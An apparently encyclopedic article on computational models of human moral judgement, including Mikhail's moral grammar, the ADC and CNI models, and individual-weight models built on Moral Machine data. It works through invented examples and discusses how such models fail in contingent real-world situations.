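# Algorithmic models of human moral judgement and their limits in contingent situations

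## What is modelled, and what makes a situation contingent

A moral judgement is a person's evaluation of an action as right, wrong, acceptable or blameworthy. An algorithmic model of moral judgement is a procedure that takes a description of an action and returns a verdict, such as the word "wrong" or a rating from 1 to 7, without the reasons. Some of these models are short formulas that psychologists fit to people's answers in experiments. Others imitate the brain or draw on recordings of it. Since 2021 computer scientists have also trained language models (neural networks that learn from text to predict and produce words) on large collections of written verdicts. Delphi is the best known of these models. Critics object that real situations are contingent, meaning that their details could always have been different and nobody wrote them down in advance. They argue that a procedure fixed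 beforehand will therefore go wrong in such situations.

"Algorithm" has a broad meaning in this field. In *Computational ethics* (2022), a manifesto for the approach, Awad, Levine and colleagues include written rules, mathematical formulas and processes that adapt by learning from data, so a neural network counts even though nobody wrote its rules. They want a theory of ethics to turn a specific input into a precise output. They criticise many theories of moral decision-making for predicting only that people will choose one thing more often in some circumstances than in others.

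### A formula and its score

An invented example shows what such a model looks like. Suppose a psychologist asks people to rate lies from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely acceptable) and arrives at this formula:

rating = 4 − 2D + 1.5H − 1S

The model's features are the properties of a case that it takes as input. D is 1 if the act deceives someone, H is 1 if it prevents harm, and S is 1 if it is self-serving. Each is 0 otherwise. The number in front of each feature is its weight, which sets how strongly the feature moves the verdict and in which direction. If a woman tells a violent man that his wife has left town, while the wife hides upstairs, she deceives him and prevents harm, so her lie gets 4 − 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

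To set the weights, the psychologist shows participants a few dozen vignettes (short written cases), marks which features each one contains, and has a computer find the weights that bring the formula's ratings closest to the participants' average ratings. A formula with enough weights can match almost any set of ratings, including the chance variation in them, so a close fit to these vignettes is weak evidence for the formula.

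Researchers therefore hold some cases back when they fit the model, then test it on those cases. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) did this with 13 decisions from each of 10,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website of dilemmas for self-driving cars. It compared the model's predictions with those of three simpler models, and the lead over one of them showed how much it helped to let weights differ from person to person. Held-out cases are a limited test because they usually come from the same source as the rest, so they test new combinations of familiar features but seldom a feature that nobody thought of.

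Studies very often measure a model's success by correlation or accuracy. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, but not whether they are at the same level. If people rated every lie exactly two points above the formula's rating, the correlation would be 1 even though every rating the formula gave was wrong. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's verdict matches people's, and it depends heavily on the mix of cases. If 90 vignettes in 100 describe things that everybody condemns, a program that always answers "wrong" is 90% accurate.

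People also disagree with one another, which limits how well a model can score on either measure. This limit is called the human agreement ceiling. If a vignette splits participants 70 to 30, no single verdict can match more than 70% of them. For average ratings, researchers can estimate the ceiling by splitting the participants into two halves and correlating the halves' averages. A model's correlation of 0.7 with the average ratings is very good if the halves correlate at 0.72, but poor if they correlate at 0.95.

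### Predicting, explaining, judging

A good score on held-out cases supports the claim that a model predicts people's verdicts. Researchers often also want to claim that the model explains how people reach those verdicts, or that it can judge in people's place. Each of these further claims needs its own evidence.

The gap between predicting and explaining is easiest to see through the work of David Marr, a researcher on human vision whose approach is the model for computational ethics. Marr (1982) held that fully understanding an information-processing machine means understanding it at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and steps it uses, and what physical parts carry out those steps. His example is a supermarket cash register. The register adds, because the order of the goods should not change the bill and a returned item should cost nothing. It uses Arabic numerals,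 working from the right and carrying. Wires and transistors carry out these steps, though a child with a pencil could follow the same ones. What happens at each level can be carried out in several ways at the level below. A register that worked in binary could print the same totals, so nobody could tell from the receipts which method it used.

A formula can predict people's moral verdicts without identifying what produced them. If every self-serving lie in a psychologist's vignettes also hurt a stranger, a formula with either feature would predict equally well, and we could not tell from the ratings which one had influenced people. The problem is worse for language models, because their inner workings need not resemble those of a human mind. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) traced the moral verdicts of 14 models to a pathway that, in its tests,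 served every good-or-bad judgement, moral or otherwise. Matching the models' outputs to people's verdicts cannot show whether people reach theirs in a similar way.

Awad and colleagues follow Marr in describing a mental ability as a transformation of input into output, precisely enough to program it. They argue that a model can copy the pattern of past human verdicts when there are plenty of them, but that this fails in a new situation for which no closely similar verdicts exist. The model then needs the process that people would use. One candidate is universalization, in which people ask how many others would want to do the same thing, estimate what would happen if all of them did it, and turn the answer into a degree of acceptability. This account describes the steps between input and output, which is Marr's middle level, and it can yield a verdict on an action without precedent.

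Even a perfect model of how people judge would not necessarily give the right answers, because it would also reproduce their oversights, confusion and dislike of particular groups. Awad and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right, from normative ethics, the study of what is right, and give a case where the two conflict. A German commission on autonomous vehicles, set up in 2016, ruled that a car must not use the victims' ages to decide whom to spare, but surveys found the public typically willing to save the young over the old. A model that predicted the public's judgements without error would break the commission's rule, and its accuracy would not show whether the public or the commission was right.

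Much of the literature uses the word "correct" without distinguishing between matching human judgement and being morally right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people scrutinise the reasoning that language models offer for their moral verdicts, is unusually careful about this distinction. It counts a verdict as correct when it matches a benchmark's label, which records what annotators agreed on and not necessarily the moral truth. Sütfeld, Gast, König and Pipa put people in a virtual car that was bound to hit one of two obstacles, and found that a simple model that assigns a value to each human, animal or object could describe their choices. Cosmos' *How self-driving cars could make moral decisions* moves in a single sentence from this finding to the claim that the model could become an algorithm with which autonomous vehicles mimic human decisions. That may be possible, but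 the experiment measured what drivers do in a simulator, and a case for handing over the decision would also have to show that they do the right thing.

Marr's top level is hard to apply here too, because someone has to say what the machine is supposed to compute. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) applies the three levels to ethics and finds "do what is moral" too broad to state as a formal problem. He instead works with specific problems defined by a particular moral theory, such as following a given set of duties. This makes success measurable but leaves open whether the theory is right.

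### What could have been otherwise

The objection from contingency goes back to Aristotle, whose *Nicomachean Ethics* separates things that cannot vary from things that can. A triangle's angles must add up to two right angles, so there is nothing to deliberate about. People deliberate about what to do, and whatever they can do is, in W. D. Ross's translation, "capable of being otherwise". Action also concerns particular situations, so Aristotle assigned it to practical wisdom, a trained ability to see what each situation requires, and denied that practical wisdom could be a science.

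By that definition a vignette is also contingent, since its author could have changed any line. But the author chose which details to include, usually because they matter, and nobody has done this for a real situation. For the dispute about algorithms, then, a contingent situation is a real one with morally relevant details that could have been otherwise and that nobody listed in advance.

Such a situation can defeat a model because a relevant feature is missing from the model's list, because a feature's effect changes in new company (an interaction), or because nobody has yet picked out the relevant facts. The invented formula is small enough to show all three. Here are its ratings for five lies, also invented:

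| Lie | Deceives (D) | Prevents harm (H) | Self-serving (S) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman misleads a violent man about where his wife is | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| A driver says his brother was at the wheel, to escape a ban he has earned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tom tells Ada he must work on Saturday, to keep her surprise party secret | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A man sends a stranger the wrong way for no reason | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
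| An applicant claims a degree she does not have | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tom's lie gets 4 − 2 = 2, close to the bottom of the scale and below the driver's. Hardly anyone would accept that rating. The formula leaves out the fact that Ada would approve of the deception as soon as she learned of it. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), a study of queue-jumping, describes the general pattern. People may think it acceptable to break a rule when the person it protects would agree, as when someone takes coffee from the desk of a colleague who would not mind. Changing the weights cannot fix the formula, because Tom's lie and the lie to the stranger have the same three values and would still get the same rating. The psychologist has to add a feature, "the deceived person would approve", with a weight of perhaps +4. That raises Tom's lie to 6 and leaves the lie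 to the stranger at 2.

The driver's lie, by contrast, gets 1.5 points for preventing harm, but the harm is his own driving ban. People give credit for sparing others harm, but few would give it to a man who spares himself a penalty he deserves. Preventing harm no longer counts in the lie's favour when it is combined with self-interest. The psychologist can fix this by adding a term for the combination, −1.5 × H × S, which lowers the driver's score to 1. (She could also say that the list lacked a feature for deserved harm; whether the model is missing a feature or a combination depends on how she describes the case.) Stenseke gives the simpler example of a customer at a salad bar who rates sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple above 9 out of 10 separately but finds them revolting together. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 3 pairs with three features to 190 with twenty, and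 the psychologist needs enough vignettes to estimate the effect of each pair that matters.

Both repairs assume that somebody has already coded each feature as 1 or 0. Suppose that Ada mentioned to Tom in the spring, in a long conversation about her father's funeral, that crowds now make her panic. The improved formula has the right feature, and its value should now be 0 instead of 1, but only someone who connects the spring remark with a party in autumn will enter the 0. This takes moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant facts from a description that does not mark them. A fitted formula leaves this work to the researcher who codes the vignettes, so its score does not measure how well a machine would do it. A language model takes the text itself as input and has to find the relevant facts there.

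### A strong objection and a weak one

Some critics conclude from such failures that no algorithm could cope with contingent situations, however good its data or design. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues for a version of this view using the halting problem, which Alan Turing used to show that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. He is criticising machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up. Groff and Symons (2023) argue more cautiously that full moral virtue, as Aristotle understood it, resists a "straightforwardly algorithmic treatment".

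The weak objection is that current methods do not handle contingent situations well, and many people who build the models agree. In their queue-jumping paper, Awad and colleagues expect explicit rules to fail when they are too general for an unusual case, and models that learn from examples to fail when an exception looks unlike anything in the training data. Average scores can hide these errors. If one held-out vignette in fifty resembles the surprise party, a model that gets all of these wrong loses only two percentage points of accuracy.

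The strong objection needs an argument about every possible procedure, because however many models fail, the next one might succeed. The weak objection rests on tests, so it can go out of date with a new model. Much also depends on what "cope" means. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", yet he leaves room for solutions that are good enough given the time and knowledge available. People also misjudge contingent situations, sometimes badly, so an objection that holds machines to perfection would disqualify people too.

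## Experiments with written cases: agent, act and outcome

Psychologists can test how much one feature of a case matters by writing two versions of a story that differ only in that feature, assigning them to readers at random and comparing the readers' ratings. If the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the feature must have caused any difference. Three well-known models of moral judgement draw on vignettes of this kind. John Mikhail's model concerns how the parts of an action relate to one another. Veljko Dubljević and his colleagues look at the agent, the act and the outcome. Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues try to separate people's regard for consequences, their regard for rules and their plain reluctance to act.

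### A grammar of actions

Mikhail, a legal scholar, used two cases that philosophers had debated for decades. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the first, a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, he can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing the man, though each act kills one person and saves five. A formula that considers only the numbers of dead and saved must rate both acts the same.

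Mikhail's explanation, set out at length in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), borrows from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Chomsky held that speakers understand a sentence by unconsciously giving it a structure, following rules they cannot state. Mikhail thinks people understand actions in a similar way, and he calls the rules a universal moral grammar.

On this account, people convert the description of a case into a tree before they judge it. They put the events in chronological order and work out which caused which. They mark a death as a bad effect and the prevention of a death as a good one. Then they infer the agent's aims, assuming that he intends the good effects and not the bad ones unless something suggests otherwise. They also add acts that are not named in the description. For example, they assume that the man on the footbridge did not agree to be pushed, although this is not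 in the description, so they count the push as battery, which is harmful contact without consent.

The trunk of the finished tree represents the agent's plan, from his bodily movements through his means to his end. Side effects branch off the trunk.

| | Lever | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| What the bystander does | Pulls the lever | Pushes the man |
| Means | Turns the trolley onto the side track | Stops the trolley with the man's body |
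| End | Saves the five | Saves the five |
| Side effect | The trolley hits one person, who dies | The man dies |

The model then applies rules to the tree. One set forbids battery and killing. Another, a version of the doctrine of double effect, lifts the prohibition if the agent foresees the harm without intending it, the good outweighs the harm and he has no better option. In the lever case, both the blow and the death are on the side branch, five lives outweigh one, and the bystander has no other way to save them, so the verdict is "permissible". In the footbridge case, the blow is on the trunk because the plan works only if the trolley hits the man, so the exception does not apply and the verdict is "forbidden". The man's death is still a side effect, since the plan would also succeed if he survived, so Mikhail needs the rule against battery as well as the one against killing.

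A model of this kind can handle cases that nobody has rated. If we replace the trolley with a runaway barge and the lever with a sluice gate, the tree keeps its shape, so the verdict should stay the same. That would be a great advantage in contingent situations. But somebody or something must build the tree before the model can apply its rules, and most of the difficulty is in building it.

Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, criticises the model here as part of a wider argument that formal systems leave out the social practices in which people learn to judge. He argues that people have to learn to see an event as a mere side effect, much as they learn a language, and that they rely on moral and cultural assumptions and technical knowledge to do so. For example, nobody could put the man's body on the trunk of the tree without knowing that a body can stop a trolley.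 He also doubts that asking people for their intuitions about dilemmas can uncover the computations behind them. Finally, he questions Mikhail's claim that the moral faculty is innate. Mikhail grants that the faculty needs suitable experience and that a hostile environment can impede it. Richter asks whether a child alone on an island, with no bad parents to learn from, grows up in a hostile environment. If so, because the child has no social life, then social life seems more basic than the innate disposition.

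Mikhail can fairly answer part of this criticism. Richter himself reports that Mikhail uses "innate" for a disposition that experience must trigger, and that he offers his arguments only as modest support. Mikhail could accept that people learn what stops a trolley and still hold that they are born ready to distinguish means from side effects, just as children learn their vocabulary but, on Chomsky's view, not the basic form of grammar. The criticism is a more serious problem for the model as an algorithm. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a dose of morphine that ends her pain and shortens her life. People dispute on moral grounds whether her death is a side effect of relieving the pain or the means of doing so, and the grammar cannot produce a verdict until they settle this.

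### Good and bad agents, deeds and outcomes

The lever and footbridge cases may also differ in what they suggest about the bystander. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, point out that most trolley experiments neither describe the agent's character nor ask about it, so people may be filling it in and thinking worse of a man who would push. In their Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, people quickly and mostly unconsciously evaluate the agent's character and intentions, the deed, and the consequences. These correspond to the main concerns of virtue ethics, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) and consequentialism.

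In its original form, the model marks each component as positive or negative. If all three are positive, the moral judgement is positive, and if all three are negative, it is negative. Dubljević and colleagues illustrate mixed cases with combinations such as A+, D−, C+ (good agent, bad deed, good consequence), which leads to a positive judgement. An example is a decent person who lies to a serial killer about where his intended victims are. The model does not include weights, so it took experiments to show how strongly each component affects the judgement.

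The first experiment used a story about a man who has stepped on a bloody needle and whose doctor suspects syphilis. For the past couple of years he has either cheated on his wife or been loyal to her. He either lies to her about what the doctor suspects or tells her the truth. Two weeks later he either turns out to be healthy or learns that he is ill and that his wife has the first symptoms. These three variations make eight versions of the story. The researchers recruited 525 people through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read all eight versions in random order and rated, from 1 to 10, how morally acceptable the man's conduct was.

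Participants who read eight versions of one story can see what the researchers are varying and may begin to answer by comparing the versions. In the second experiment, therefore, each of 786 participants read only one version of the syphilis story, then one version of a story with higher stakes. In the second story, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels. He either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck, and the four passengers and the pilot either survive or die.

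The table gives the number of points by which the average rating rose when a component was good instead of bad.

| Component | Syphilis, experiment 1 | Syphilis, experiment 2 | Hijacking, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.86 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
| Deed | 4.44 | 4.17 | 1.46 |
| Consequence | 0.55 | 1.21 | 2.93 |

All nine effects were statistically significant. The deed mattered most in the low-stakes story, and the consequences mattered most in the high-stakes one. The order for the syphilis story stayed the same in the second experiment, which suggests that it did not come from reading the versions side by side.

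The components also interacted. In the second experiment, telling the truth improved the loyal husband's rating by 2.3 points more than the unfaithful husband's. Dubljević and colleagues suggest that a good deed confirms a good character, while a lie makes people doubt it. In early interviews, some readers said that the loyal husband who lied had perhaps never had the chance to cheat. The hijacking story showed no such bonus, and the good deed there raised the rating by about one point less when everybody survived.

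The ratings do not fit a simple count of pluses and minuses. One can calculate the average rating for each version from the weights and interactions in the first experiment. The loyal husband who lies, and whose scare turns out to be a false alarm, has two pluses and a minus, which was supposed to lead to a positive judgement, but he gets 4.0, below the middle of the scale. The unfaithful husband who tells the truth, and whose wife falls ill, has only one plus but gets 6.0.

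In the main result, deeds counted most when little was at stake and consequences when much was. However, the experiments used only one story for each level of stakes, and the stories differ in many other ways. The bad deed is a lie in one and a crippling blow to an armed hijacker in the other, and "agent" means a man's marital record in one and his motive in the other. We cannot tell from two stories whether the stakes or some other difference changed the weights. Dubljević and colleagues allow that the particular situations may explain why the interactions differed.

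Later studies by the same group and by others using the model support the more cautious reading. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* found that when the deed was bad, the agent and the consequences seemed to have no effect. Good consequences strengthened the effect of a good deed in that study but had weakened it in the hijacking story.

The results for traffic are stranger, because they differed between written and filmed versions of the same events. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) defined the agent component as the driver's character and intentions, the deed as compliance with traffic rules, and the consequence as the outcome of the manoeuvre. Philosophers rated written low-stakes stories, and all three components affected their ratings. In *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), 457 professional ethicists either read nearly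 the same texts or watched video clips of the same events. In one story, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. Obeying the rules raised ratings by 1.66 points among those who watched the clips but lowered them by 1.37 among those who read the texts. A collision made a difference of almost two points in the texts and practically none in the clips.

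Cecchini and colleagues say that they have no compelling explanation for the reversal, though the readers may have regarded the traffic offences as trivial. In a second study, 146 students watched similar scenes on a 360-degree screen, and this time all three components had effects in the expected direction. The driver's character had by far the largest effect, at about three points, compared with less than one for each of the others. According to the rule about stakes, the deed should have had the largest effect in these low-stakes stories. The weight measured for a component depends partly on how vividly its two versions are written, and the researchers accept that they may have inflated the effect of character by describing the drivers in very strong terms, as an abusive parent or a man who is cruel to a stray dog.

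Dubljević has wanted to put the model into machines from early on. In NC State's announcement of the 2018 experiments, *Study Offers Insight Into How People Judge Good From Bad*, he said he was working on using such frameworks as the basis for AI and self-driving cars. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, 2020) proposed the model as an alternative to programming cars with a single moral theory such as utilitarianism. Five years later, he and Daniel Shussett expressed it in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, for the AI systems that run "smart cities" (NC State, 2025). Shussett said in AlphaGalileo's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically* (2025) that the next step was to test it in simulations, and that real-world tests could follow if it behaved consistently.

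This work has not yet produced a working machine, and much remains to be done. Cecchini and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that future research would need to turn a model of judgement into one that can guide a vehicle's decisions. Their own scenes showed human drivers. A vehicle would also have to determine for itself the values that the researchers wrote into their stories.

### Separating rules from results

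Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may respect the rule against killing, care little about the five, or dislike intervening in anything, and the refusal alone does not show which. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a review of research with the CNI model, gives an example of how this can confuse interpretation. People with strong psychopathic traits choose to sacrifice one person for several more often than others do. Gawronski and Ng think the more likely explanation is that these people mind less about causing harm, rather than that they care more about the general good.

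The CNI model separates three influences: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). To measure them, researchers write each dilemma in four variants. In one dilemma the participant directs a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In the first variant the virus kills children and old people, and the only drug that stops it from spreading would kill the student, who would otherwise survive. Giving her the drug breaks a norm but does more good than harm. In the second variant the virus only causes stomach cramps, so giving her the drug does more harm than good. In the other two variants the student will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which may spread the virus. Here a norm requires the director to act, and acting does more good than harm if the virus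 causes cramps but not if it kills.

The model is a tree with three forks. With probability C, the consequences decide the answer. If they do not, the norm decides it with probability N. If the norm does not decide it either, the participant follows a general habit, doing nothing with probability I and acting with probability 1 − I. When a norm forbids an act with good consequences, as in the first variant, two paths through the tree lead to action: the consequences decide, or neither consequences nor norm decides and the participant acts anyway. The probability of acting is therefore

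C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.6, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.3 + 0.168 = 0.468. The same values give a probability for each of the other variants:

| | Benefits greater than costs | Costs greater than benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act | 0.468 | 0.168 |
| Norm requires the act | 0.748 | 0.448 |

The first variant has the form of a trolley case and would provide very little information by itself, because a group with no regard for consequences (C = 0), little regard for norms (N = 0.22) and a slight preference for action (I = 0.4) would also act with probability 0.78 × 0.6 = 0.468. The second variant distinguishes this group, because its members still act at the same rate when the costs exceed the benefits, while the rate in the table drops to 0.168.

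Researchers estimate C, N and I from how often people choose to act in each variant. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction*, which compared people addicted to the internet with a control group, estimated C at 0.12, N at 0.249 and I at 0.451 across all participants. By these estimates, about two thirds of the answers depended on neither consequences nor norms (0.88 × 0.751 = 0.66). The addicted group had a much lower N than the controls (0.197 against 0.364), but the two groups did not differ significantly in C. If the study had used only trolley cases, the addicted group's weaker regard for norms could have been mistaken for a stronger concern for the greater good.

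C and N also seem fairly stable in individuals. Gawronski and Ng report correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 between two tests a month apart. The correlation for I was only 0.41, so a person's I score predicts poorly how they will behave next time.

### The dispute over the tree

Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, object mainly to the order of the steps in the decision tree. They argue that someone who considered consequences first, and norms only if the consequences did not settle the matter, would never feel torn between the two, yet feeling torn is what makes a case a dilemma. And if people do consider the two in sequence, they might just as well begin with norms. Liu and Liao replace the tree with subtraction. Their C is the average rise in the rate of action when the benefits come to exceed the costs, their N is the average rise when a norm requires the act instead of forbidding it, and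 A, which replaces I, is the average rate of action over all four variants.

For the table above, Liu and Liao's method gives C = 0.3, as before, but N = 0.28 instead of 0.4, because it counts the same answers differently. The tree in effect attributes 30% of answers to consequences, 28% to norms and the remaining 42% to habit. Liu and Liao calculate N as a share of all answers, which gives 28%. In the CNI model, N is a share of the 70% not attributed to consequences, which gives 40%.

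Feng and Liu (2022), in *Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making*, call the higher figure an overestimate, but it is one only if N is meant to be a share of all answers. How N is defined can affect comparisons between groups. If one group bases more of its answers on consequences and fewer on habit than another, but both base 28% on norms, the first group has a higher N in the CNI model and the same N in the CAN algorithm.

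Defenders of the CNI model have a good reply to the complaint about order. Gawronski and Ng define C, N and I as probabilities of patterns of response, and a pattern of response need not reflect what came first in somebody's mind. Gawronski and his colleagues also tried the tree with norms first in their original paper and, as Liu and Liao acknowledge, found all their reported effects again. Liu and Liao's own reanalysis led to almost the same conclusions about differences between groups.

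However, a tree that starts with norms, with N = 0.28, C = 0.417 and I = 0.6, produces exactly the four probabilities in the table. So does a third tree that Liu and Liao propose, in which the stronger of the two considerations determines the choice. The three trees only divide the same responses in different ways, so any set of answers fits all three equally well. The CNI model can measure how much consequences and norms influence people's choices, but it does not identify the steps by which they choose, which is Marr's middle level.

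Some other complaints are about measurement. Early versions of the CNI model gave values only for groups, so they could not be correlated with individual traits, but Liu and Liao note that a version for individuals now exists. Feng and Liu add that C and N cannot fall below zero in the model, although some people choose the opposite of what both the norm and the consequences favour. The CAN algorithm can give such people negative scores. When Feng and Liu reanalysed an experiment on dilemmas in a foreign language, they found more of these "perverse" answers than in the participants' native language. They attributed some of these answers to careless reading, which a negative score would record as an aversion to good consequences.

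### What a change of one element can establish

Outside the laboratory, good character, honest conduct and good outcomes often go together, but the eight versions of the syphilis story vary them independently. Participants in the second experiment were randomly assigned to versions, so we can be confident that the lie itself lowered the ratings, and that the people who read about it were not just harsher judges to begin with.

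This confidence is justified only to the extent that the researchers changed just one thing. In the hospital dilemma, they could change the consequences by altering a few words to make a deadly virus mild, but to reverse the norm they had to replace the drug with a journey home. Participants may also see something in a case that the researchers did not intend. Feng and Liu report an example from two critics of the CNI model, Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin. One variant asks whether to kill a comatose patient, who is going to die anyway, so that five people with unspecified "health problems" can have his organs. The researchers who wrote it counted both the norm and the consequences against killing him. A reader might reasonably think that anyone who needs a transplant must be seriously ill, and that saving five such people outweighs the death of one who is already dying. If she therefore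 approved of killing him, the model would count her answer as perverse, even though she had weighed the consequences carefully.

Researchers try to remove ambiguity from their vignettes beforehand, which makes the vignettes less like real situations. Dubljević and colleagues began with seven scenarios. Expert reviewers found one implausible, test readers kept asking for clarification of two more, and another two failed a check on whether readers evaluated the good and bad versions of each component (agent, deed and consequence) differently. In the two scenarios that remained, the three components were easy to tell apart.

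A significant effect also cannot show that the chosen features are enough. In the second experiment, the three components accounted for about 47% of the variation in ratings of the syphilis story and 34% for the hijacking. Part of the remaining variation is disagreement between people, which no list of features would remove. But every participant read about the same needle and the same hijacked plane, so we cannot tell from these figures what would happen if those details changed as well.

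In the ADC model, Tom's lie to Ada about her surprise party is a good agent's lie with a good outcome. The weights from the syphilis story would give it 4.0, the same as the loyal husband's lie about his health. One could avoid this result by counting the deed as good because Ada would approve, but the model has no rule for when a lie becomes a good deed. An experiment could easily settle whether her approval matters, but researchers would first have to identify it as a factor to vary.

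## Models of personal weights and exceptions to rules

The experiments with the syphilis story and the hijacking produced one set of weights for all participants. But people differ in how much they care about honesty or about the young, and the same person may condemn an act in one situation and accept it in another. Researchers have built several models to capture this variation. Some use large surveys to estimate separate weights for each person. Others describe when people think it is acceptable to break an everyday rule, or sort situations into contexts in which people judge the same act differently. Together, these models are the best answer so far to the objection that an algorithm must be rigid.

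### The Moral Machine

The first of these models uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that presents dilemmas for self-driving cars. In each scenario, a car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors choose the outcome they prefer, and each session has 13 scenarios. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

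"The Moral Machine Experiment" needed many responses because its scenarios varied nine things: whether the characters were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, men or women, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, and crossing legally or illegally; how many there were on each side; and whether saving them required a swerve. A typical survey tests one such preference or a combination of two or three, but combining a dozen produces millions of possible scenarios.

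The strength of a preference was measured as the difference between how often visitors spared characters with one property and how often they spared characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For age the difference was 0.49. Since a choice between a young group and an old one spares exactly one of them, this means visitors saved the young about three times in four. They also strongly preferred humans to pets and larger groups to smaller ones. They had weaker preferences for women over men, fit people over less fit people, and executives over homeless people.

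Almost half a million visitors answered questions about themselves. None of the six characteristics covered, such as income or religious views, reversed any of the nine preferences. Countries differed more and fell into three clusters. The preference for the young, for example, was weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

One objection is that drivers hardly ever face such dilemmas. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that nobody knows how often they occur, since drivers who die cannot report one and drivers who survive may not have noticed one. They reply that people need to agree on a solution in advance, however rare the cases are. This is a fair reply, but the scenarios also differ from driving in kind. The visitor knows who will die, sees roughly how old everyone is, has exactly two options and can think for as long as she likes. A real car has uncertain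 estimates and many options. It may have to decide how close to pass a cyclist in order to stay clear of an oncoming lorry, when a crash with either is very unlikely. The researchers note that cars will more commonly have to distribute risks of this sort. One could multiply the survey's preferences by the probabilities of harm, but nothing in the survey shows that people would accept the result.

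The survey also asks people which outcome they prefer, and a preference is not quite the same as a moral judgement. Someone can prefer that the car spare the child without thinking the other choice is wrong.

Even a survey of this size does not by itself show which features matter. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), a paper on how to learn from the same data, points out that researchers first have to work out the relevant factors. A simple list of the scenarios' features yields more than 11,000 combinations of three, any of which might have its own effect, and the scenarios allow combinations of up to forty features.

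### Estimating one person's weights

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Richard Kim and his colleagues used the survey to estimate how individual visitors weigh the features. Their model first converts each outcome into numbers. The site has twenty characters, including an old man and a female doctor. They describe the characters and their circumstances with 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor", and count how many of the spared characters have each one. A female doctor adds one to both "female" and "doctor", so a choice about her also provides evidence about how the visitor values other women and other doctors.

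Each person has a weight for every feature. Adding up the weights of everyone whom an option spares gives the option's utility, which is the value that the person places on it. The model then subtracts the utility of staying on course from the utility of swerving. If the difference is U, the probability that the person chooses to swerve is given by the logistic function:

1 / (1 + e^−U)

The probability is 0.5 when U is 0. It approaches 1 as swerving becomes more attractive and 0 as swerving becomes less attractive, but it never reaches either, so the model allows for people who sometimes choose against their own weights.

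Suppose the car will kill a girl crossing on a red light unless it swerves and kills an old man crossing on green. Anna and Ben, two invented visitors, would weigh this choice as follows.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for "young" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Weight for "female" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight for "crossing on red" | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Weight for "old" | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Utility of swerving (spares the girl) | 0.7 | −0.5 |
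| Utility of staying (spares the old man) | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Difference, U | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Probability of swerving | 0.77 | 0.31 |

For Anna, the calculation is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2) = 1 / 1.301 = 0.77. The table leaves out the value of a human life as such, because there is one life on each side and they cancel out, so her negative utility for staying does not mean that she wants the old man dead.

It is difficult to estimate 18 weights for someone who has made only 13 choices. Kim and colleagues use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person as a member of a group, such as a country. They assume that people's weights follow a bell curve around the group average, and they estimate the average, the spread and each person's weights together. Anna's estimated weights stay close to the group average until her own choices provide evidence that hers differ. The model also estimates how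 the weights are correlated. If people who value babies highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, one choice Anna makes about a baby changes the estimates of both weights.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on groups of 4 to 128 people by fitting it to each person's first eight choices and predicting the other five. The predictions became more accurate as the group grew, because each additional person improved the estimate of the average. A rival model that gave everyone separate weights but had no group did not improve, since it could not use one person's choices to predict another's. The researchers show the accuracies as curves on a graph and give no percentages in the text, so their discussion supports a ranking of the models more than a claim about how closely any of them matches people. To judge how closely the best model does, we would also need to know how often people make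 the same choice when they see the same dilemma twice.

Kim and colleagues also examined response times for 22,451 choices by visitors from the United States. They found that people answered faster when the model's probability was far from 0.5, as we would expect if people compare the values of the two options and need longer when the values are close. But any model that predicts choices well will tend to identify the close cases, whatever steps it uses, so the response times are only weak evidence that people add up weights.

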